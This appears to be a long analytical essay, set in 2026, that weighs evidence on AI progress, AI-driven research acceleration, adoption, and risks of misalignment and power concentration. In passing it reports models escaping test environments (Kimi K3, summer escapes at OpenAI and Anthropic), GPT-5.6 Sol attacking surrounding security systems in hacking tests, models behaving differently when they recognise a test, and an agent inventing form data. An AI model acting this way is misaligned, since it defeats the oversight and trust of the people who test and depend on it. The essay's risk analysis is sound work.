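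*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The human completion times were also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its tests in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

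On November 20, METR published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

These numbers have serious critics. Marcus objected in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) that METR's whole approach is flawed because it judges how hard a problem is for AI by how long it takes a person. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are contrived. For instance, few of the tasks have a penalty for mistakes, and none require the model to work with anyone else. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

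In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested part of Marcus's complaint by reanalyzing results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, while longer tasks became steadily harder. If he is right, much of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 required little improvement in ability, because it crossed the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. But this can't explain the later progress, from less than an hour to a working week.

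The critics give good reasons not to treat a 40-hour horizon as the ability to do anyone's job for a week, but they give much less reason to expect progress to level off. Although a flawed test can exaggerate what a model can do, models are still improving at something if the scores keep rising while the flaws stay the same.

### Where a ceiling could still be

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, also covers some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

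Skeptics can explain why AI might get stuck here. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well when a computer can check each solution immediately. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research project, because people may disagree about what counts as success and may not know for years whether the project succeeded.

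Even so, models seem to be improving at judgment too. According to the same article, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the tests were useful, unless a test can be competently designed without being worth running. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models did poorly on them.

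Marcus and LeCun haven't changed their minds about the larger question. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported in September that Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, although OpenAI says it saturates the foundation's test. LeCun still calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. Neither view conflicts with the test scores, because a system can solve every problem in FrontierMath and still lack abilities that people have.

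In *「超知能」近づく？*, a September article for MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, Gebru and Bender argue that AI companies' mathematical breakthroughs over the summer were less original than they looked. This caution is also useful for benchmarks like FrontierMath, whose problems already have known answers.

So the expectation that progress would soon level off has proved wrong, but the claim that AI will never match people in every way has not been disproved. Skeptics who argue that AI has a ceiling now have to place it well above what many expected in 2025, or limit it to work that needs judgment. Zvi's *AI #195* lists still newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so even the latest of these scores may soon be out of date.

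### The prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will rarely surpass people by as much as it has in chess, even if it keeps improving. They argue that people in many areas already do about as well as possible, because their remaining mistakes are due to chance.

They name two such areas in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. One is forecasting events such as elections, where they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act "against their own self-interest."

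*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This seems to meet most of Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions, because canvassers are trained humans and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful.

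The open question is whether giving to charity goes against a person's self-interest. Narayanan and Kapoor gave their answer in 2025, before the preprint existed, when they discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They said such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade people to do something dangerous, because people often give to charity voluntarily. They can therefore reject the new donations as evidence without changing their standard.

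That standard is hard to apply, though, because it depends on what self-interest means. Every donation goes against self-interest if the term means only money. If it means whatever a person thinks is worth doing, almost nobody who has been persuaded acts against it, because persuasion changes what they think is worth doing. The most useful definition is probably between these, and would say that people act against their self-interest when they do something they would regret if they knew the facts, such as giving a password to a stranger or sending their savings to a fraudster. Researchers can't ethically take people's savings, but they could compare AI with skilled humans at writing the fake phishing emails that companies send to train their employees.

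The donation experiment weakens the reasoning behind the prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor thought human persuaders were already close to the limit of what is possible, but the canvassers clearly weren't, at least at raising money. Perhaps people are harder to persuade when they have more to lose, so human persuaders could still be close to the limit for dangerous requests. But this is a new argument about the people being persuaded, and the donation experiment can't test it.

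### The prediction about forecasting

AI has also won a Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events. This counts against the view that AI can't compete with good human forecasters.

It is less clear whether this contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they had teams with tools in mind. Averaging several good forecasters' estimates cancels out some of their mistakes, so the average often beats most of the individuals. An AI could therefore beat every person in a tournament and still lose to a few of them working together.

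Winning one tournament also doesn't prove much about skill. Suppose ten AI systems and ten people, all equally good, enter a tournament. An AI will win half the time. To show that AI is meaningfully better, the same system would have to beat strong teams over many questions, by more than luck could explain. Elections and wars happen often enough for a fair test, but the test would take more than one tournament.

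Narayanan and Kapoor also say in the 2025 essay that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If an AI won a tournament mostly because its percentages were better calibrated, Narayanan and Kapoor could call this a minor advantage. But choosing good percentages is a large part of what forecasters do. If an AI kept beating well-equipped teams this way, it would be hard to deny that the prediction had failed.

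### How much AI research can AI do?

Recursive self-improvement would speed up progress in everything else, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

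OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. OpenAI's specialists also said that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

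These results are much lower than METR's. On METR's tests, the best models complete about half of tasks that take a person a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents complete slightly less than half of tasks that take two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. He estimates that AI reaches that rate on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools. By his estimates, the task lengths based on benchmark scores are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

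Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are skilled but new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. An expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. But a tenfold difference in speed isn't enough to explain Naam's figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for warning in 2025 that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is in professional work. The results from inside the labs are consistent with that warning. By contrast, the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by more than a hundredfold, according to Naam. The AI 2027 team had warned, however, that benchmark times and real times might differ, and has since revised its forecasts.

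### AI's effect on the pace of research

AI can speed up research without being able to do much of it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and talking to its staff.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

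METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, though it calls this figure uncertain. If the figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the public must then rely on METR's judgment.

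METR also warned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. Naam cites a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training isn't responsible, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

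Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than the company's progress suggests. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. But if the employees are even half right, most of the time they save isn't leading to better models. They may be waiting for experiments to finish, or saving time on work that wasn't limiting the company's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of delay in the wider economy, and it seems to occur even in a company that builds AI.

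Independent tests of AI doing research by itself have been less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In about two years, volunteers cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labor. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

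In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor list an August essay, also based on two case studies, titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

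Two case studies are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since. But the case studies don't contradict the labs' figures. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still choose most of the questions and decide which results to believe, so an agent that handles only the engineering saves them a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to choose questions and judge results as well. METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

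Recursive self-improvement could still stall, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if better models speed up research more than the added difficulty slows it down. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times and isn't confident in that conclusion.

Zvi says METR's result puts progress several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline, whereas Naam's figures put AI far behind it. But Zvi compares the forecast with the speed of research, while Naam compares it with the length of real tasks that AI can do alone.

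### Businesses use more AI but gain little so far

Testing the forecast of slow diffusion requires evidence from outside the labs. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*. The figures come from a US Census Bureau survey that asked the same question throughout. If the share kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

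This overstates how fast AI is spreading compared with electrification, where motors took 20 years to go from less than 5% of factory power to just over half. A firm can say it uses AI when a few employees have a chatbot, whereas the electrification figures measure how much of the work motors did. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about personal computers. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while only 20% had adopted PCs within three years. But PCs were expensive, and their buyers may have used them far more.

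Large companies have moved faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. These figures rely on companies' own answers, and companies may not know how AI has affected their profits. Still, if agents were quickly transforming businesses, more companies would probably report an effect.

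Software companies should be the first to benefit from AI, because it is best at programming and they can use it without waiting for a regulator. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study of this by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper figure, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity as before.

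People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find customers, and AI speeds up those jobs much less than it speeds up writing code. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted something close to this. Some of the extra activity may also have produced code that nobody needed.

But slow benefits don't prove that diffusion is the cause. A company might get little from AI because it hasn't reorganized, or because the AI isn't good enough at the parts of the job that matter. In May, fasterplease argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record on METR's tests wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Their distrust could last for decades if it comes from habit, but it could fade quickly if it comes from real mistakes that the models stop making.

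OpenAI's researchers have the tools, the skills and a reason to use AI agents, and they have adopted them quickly. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, 62% more than in September. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher said 40% of their team's staff. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices itself, and its employees have reasons to admire its products, but their use still shows that some groups can adopt AI quickly while the wider economy adopts it slowly.

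Some supporters of the normal technology view trust investors' judgment more than benchmarks, and Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people on his side prefer to look at market indicators. That evidence doesn't clearly favor them, since Newsroom America describes Anthropic's recent stock market debut as a blockbuster. But investors may simply expect a very profitable normal technology, and a share price doesn't show whether they also expect AI to transform society.

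Acemoglu's forecast is even harder to test at this stage, because his upper estimate, about 0.07% a year, is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in national productivity. The adoption figures fit his forecast reasonably well, but they would also fit one several times higher.

### Could anything prove the diffusion thesis wrong?

A forecast may seem impossible to disprove if no new model can count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. They also expect benchmarks to disappoint. They compare AI researchers to climbers who reach what looked like the summit, only to see a higher one behind it. By this reasoning, a perfect score on one test just shows that the field needs a harder test, so someone could watch AI pass every test for years without changing their mind.

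Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their thesis is about something else. Its core is that a long chain of events connects better AI to changes in society, and that people can intervene along the way. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they call this a "very weak claim" and say many readers find it "almost tautological." They add that accepting this account of cause and effect means accepting the thesis, whatever one thinks about particular effects of AI.

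If that is the whole thesis, the critics are right that it could hardly be proved wrong. Even the AI 2027 scenario has a chain of events between a better model and a changed world. But the thesis then can't justify low expectations, because a long chain of events can still unfold quickly. Skeptics who want to dismiss a catastrophe need the stronger claim that the chain will take decades.

That claim can turn out to be false, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They predicted that adoption would remain slow where mistakes have serious consequences, and that the economic effects would be gradual. If hospitals and courts handed most of their decisions to AI within five years, the prediction of slow adoption would clearly be wrong. However, early evidence can't confirm a forecast about decades, even though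 it can refute one. Twenty months of slow adoption fits their view, but we could see the same thing shortly before adoption sped up.

It is also reasonable for the skeptics to ignore a single release. No one can tell from a model on the day it comes out how quickly hospitals will change, just as no one could tell from Sprague's motor in 1885 how long factories would take to rebuild. It would be much less reasonable to ignore a series of releases that each spread faster than the last.

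In a footnote to their 2025 guide, they give critics something more definite by conceding that they are more likely to be wrong if researchers achieve recursive self-improvement. This is in tension with the main text, where they say their argument holds even if AI starts improving itself. They can hold both views if the footnote is about their forecast and the main text is about the long chain of events, but they need to make clear which claim they are asking readers to believe.

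The concession also needs a definition of "achieve." Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and they expected its role to grow gradually instead of taking off at a single moment. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with a gradual but surprisingly fast process. If people remain involved at every stage, Narayanan and Kapoor could say that nobody has achieved recursive self-improvement, however fast AI improves.

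Anthropic has set a more measurable threshold for itself. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company would reach it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't reached this threshold. METR's estimate in November was close to it, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. People can still reasonably disagree, since METR attributes only part of the acceleration to AI and the range of possible figures is wide. But better data could settle this disagreement, unlike one that depends on what "achieve" means.

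## Which evidence should make a skeptic reconsider which risk?

New evidence about AI can make misalignment, concentration of power, or both look more likely, depending on which number in the earlier model it changes. Signs that transformative AI is coming raise p, the chance that it arrives within the period that matters for today's priorities, and so raise the estimates of both risks. Other evidence doesn't change p and affects the estimate of only one risk.

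### Sorting the evidence

The most telling evidence for both risks would be AI agents that reliably finish long, real jobs without human intervention. Benchmarks measure this poorly. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their accuracy. If an insurance company let agents handle its claims for a year and found that their mistakes cost no more than its employees' had, that would be better evidence than another perfect test score.

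Rapid adoption in high-stakes jobs would also raise both risks. Hospitals and courts have a lot to lose from mistakes, so if they quickly handed decisions to AI, that would probably mean they had found it reliable. They would also be giving up the protection of slow diffusion. But a hospital might adopt AI only because its budget had shrunk, so a skeptic should look at error rates as well as adoption.

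For misalignment alone, the most important evidence is unintended behavior that a system conceals and keeps up. Ordinary mistakes matter much less. In a test by Kapoor and colleagues, an agent invented a phone number on a form for Apple instead of asking for the real one, and the researchers noticed only when they reviewed its records. If a model kept inventing details in unrelated jobs, hid them from its users, and continued after its developer trained it to stop, a skeptic should raise m, the chance that transformative AI leads to a misalignment catastrophe.

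It also matters whether the same behavior appears at several companies. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute, though it didn't try to attack other companies' websites. This makes it harder to blame the summer's escapes entirely on carelessness at OpenAI and Anthropic.

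Good behavior should lower m, but by less than bad behavior raises it. A model with something to hide would have a reason to behave well in a test and little reason to behave badly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with extremely hard hacking tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That looks like an improvement, but Kapoor and colleagues say that models increasingly recognize when they are in a test and sometimes change their behavior.

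Forethought's recommendations can serve as a checklist of warning signs for concentration of power. The organization wants several independent groups to have access to the strongest AI, armies to buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A skeptic should raise c, the chance that transformative AI leads to extreme concentration of power, when a government or company acts against these recommendations. Exclusive access to the strongest AI may be the earliest sign, because a few people can have it before any army or ministry has adopted AI.

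Police forces and armies that use today's AI without outside checks also provide evidence about f, the chance of extreme concentration of power without transformative AI. China's purchases of facial recognition are an example. If similar tools helped a government survive an economic collapse or a split in its leadership, a skeptic should raise their estimate of f, even if AI never improved again.

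### A worked update

Suppose a skeptic starts with p at 5%, m and c at 20%, and f at 2%, as in the earlier illustration. Misalignment risk is then 1% and concentration risk is 2.9%. Now the insurance company reports its successful year. The skeptic thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming and a 15% chance if it isn't, so the news is four times as likely in the first case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

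> new odds = old odds × 4

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is 4 chances in 23, or about 17%. Misalignment risk rises to about 3.5%, and concentration risk to about 5.1%.

Misalignment risk has more than tripled, while concentration risk hasn't quite doubled, because f never depended on transformative AI. The other numbers matter too:

| What the skeptic learns | Misalignment risk | Concentration risk |
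|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1% | 2.9% |
| Transformative AI looks more likely (p rises to 17%) | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| AI systems hide persistent goals (m doubles to 40%) | 2% | 2.9% |
| A few people control the strongest AI (c doubles to 40%) | 1% | 3.9% |
| Limited AI helps rulers more than expected (f doubles to 4%) | 1% | 4.8% |

For this skeptic, doubling f raises concentration risk almost as much as the insurance company's news does. People who are confident that AI will stay limited should therefore closely watch how governments use the AI they already have. They often watch new models instead, which provide little evidence about f.

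The same rule applies if no company reports such a year. The skeptic then compares a 40% chance with an 85% chance, and p falls to about 2.4%. A second, independent sign as strong as the first would raise p from 17% to about 46%. Two benchmarks that both test mathematics aren't independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

Someone who starts at p = 0.5% would reach only about 2% after the insurance company's news, with misalignment risk at 0.4% and concentration risk at about 2.4%. This is a reasonable response to one surprise. But after several independent surprises, a skeptic who still hadn't changed priorities would need to explain why none of them counted.

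Skeptics who distrust such percentages, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, can still write down in advance which events would surprise them. This makes it harder to explain those events away later.

### Who got the strongest hacking models

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how hard the signs of concentrated power can be to interpret. Anthropic kept the model from the public because hackers might exploit its skill at finding software flaws, but gave it to about 50 organizations to help them fix their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners and promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

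Anthropic chose the partners, but the White House soon influenced who else could join. *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (The Star, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed a plan to give 120 companies access. They reportedly objected because computing power was short, but Anthropic denied the shortage in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Some government agencies wanted the model themselves, even though the Pentagon was still in a dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026).

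On June 2, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but said the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws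 that other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called this a temporary step and said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

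OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities when it was about to release the model more widely. In September it gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities and planned to add more defenders later. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for finding and exploiting flaws, to selected security customers. Early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also among Anthropic's first partners.

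These limits have a good safety reason, but they keep such models from almost everyone, not just criminals. A hospital that isn't on the list depends on its software suppliers being on it. People with access can find flaws before others know they exist, and an intelligence agency among them might exploit a flaw instead of reporting it. The companies also have money at stake, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees cyber defense sales as a critical source of revenue.

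Some of the benefits reach people without access to the model. Anthropic says its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and repairing widely used software protects even people who have never heard of the model. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion program to subsidize access for public agencies and essential services with little money.

This history should probably make a skeptic raise c a little. In June a few officials decided, with little outside scrutiny, who could use the strongest models. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Still, a secret seizure of power would be difficult with about 200 organizations on the access list, including direct rivals, and OpenAI had a comparable program within months. It would be much more worrying if the list shrank to one agency and no rival could catch up.

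### Warning systems

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changes, which requires a way to notice the change. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) built a common system for testing agents at coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. In most cases, making a model reason for longer reduced its accuracy. They also published the agents' records so that other researchers could see how an agent reached its answer and whether it cheated.

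This helps test whether agents are becoming reliable, but it still relies on benchmarks. CRUX, a project that Kapoor and colleagues introduced in April 2026, instead gives an agent one long real-world task. Its 17 researchers have different expectations of AI and plan to run a new test every month or two.

In the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote the app, published a privacy policy, filled out Apple's forms and submitted everything in 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The researchers had to step in once, when the agent couldn't find its login details, though this could have been avoided. The test cost about $1,000, of which the work itself cost $25 and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before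 publishing, because spammers might soon be able to submit thousands of apps this way.

That is a useful early warning that its recipient could act on. CRUX suits this purpose because its researchers may help the agent past incidental obstacles, such as a test that blocks bots, to find out what AI can do at its best. But one success with some help is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed alone, which matters more for predicting adoption. The researchers also tell the agent that it is in a test, which is sensible for measuring ability but makes CRUX a poor way to catch a model that hides its goals.

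Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to be required to report failures, so that people can learn about harm that has already happened. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it includes only what journalists hear about and choose to cover. It could easily miss an escape during a company's private tests, or an executive's demand for a model without safeguards. Reports would be more useful if companies also said how many times they had run their models, since ten escapes in a hundred runs are far more worrying than ten in a million.

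Employees may be the only people who see the signs of a secret power grab. Winter and Bullock want legal protection and secure channels for staff who report dangers to the government. Staff should also be able to use those channels to reach a legislature or court, because the head of the government might be the one giving dangerous orders.

None of these systems comes with a clear threshold for changing policy. CRUX defined success in its first test as getting the app published, and it counted how often people had to help. It didn't say what a similar success at running a clinic or a research project should mean for policy on open-weight models, for example. This fits the broader view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who list an essay arguing that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts and so have little reason to set a threshold. But policymakers need to know when to change course, and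 without a threshold they can always wait for one more test.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only the goal. Astra was the first model to reach this level, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the safeguards. However, OpenAI wrote the threshold for this rating, judged whether Astra had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

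Skeptics could write their own thresholds. For instance, they might agree to reconsider open release if outside experts judged that agents had completed 18 out of 20 month-long jobs, in several industries, without help. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know them before the results came in.

### What can wait for a warning

A skeptic can safely postpone a policy if governments can introduce it quickly once a warning arrives. A company can easily withdraw access to a model that runs on its own servers. For example, Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day that it was removing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The shutdown disrupted its customers, but Anthropic could restore access later.

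Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from use, because every downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer deletes the original. According to Ding and Anderson, the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Ordering DeepSeek to withdraw its model wouldn't have stopped anyone who already had a copy.

Developers therefore have to take precautions before release. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, and Z.ai warned organizations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. A company can also offer a model on its own servers for a few months before releasing the weights. This delays some of the benefits of openness, but a government or company that learns something alarming in those months can still stop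 the release.

Delay helps only if defenders use the time. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that restricting access may help in the short run, but say efforts like Project Glasswing aren't enough on their own. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so another six months of searching might only add to the flaws waiting to be repaired.

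Laws are easier to reverse than the release of a model's weights, but often harder than legislators expect. Winter and Bullock warn that governments tend to keep a system of regulation even if it fits the technology badly. This gives skeptics a good reason to oppose a detailed licensing law today, but a much weaker reason to oppose hiring experts or collecting information, which a government can easily stop doing.

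Those preparations are also slow. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers that are flexible enough to be useful. If this takes three years and a clear warning comes one year before the danger, a government would have to start two years before the warning. The time between warning and danger could be even shorter. OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026, and it rated Astra "Critical" about seven months later.

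Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on preparation. A skeptic who puts p at 5% doesn't have to agree, since the money could also go to hospitals or flood defenses. But a testing team of a few dozen people costs very little compared with a national budget, and it would also help with ordinary AI failures.

Preparing for misalignment can increase the risk of concentration of power. An agency that tests every new model before release gets early access to the strongest AI, and the president may control that agency. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, so that someone outside the president's control can understand what the agency is doing.

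Warnings about a seizure of power may also come too late because the people who should respond could be the ones causing the danger. Forethought therefore wants protections in place before AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Skeptics can agree to this at little risk, since a rule against one person controlling too many military robots would do almost no harm if capable ones never arrive. The rule will be much harder to pass once a head of state commands such robots.
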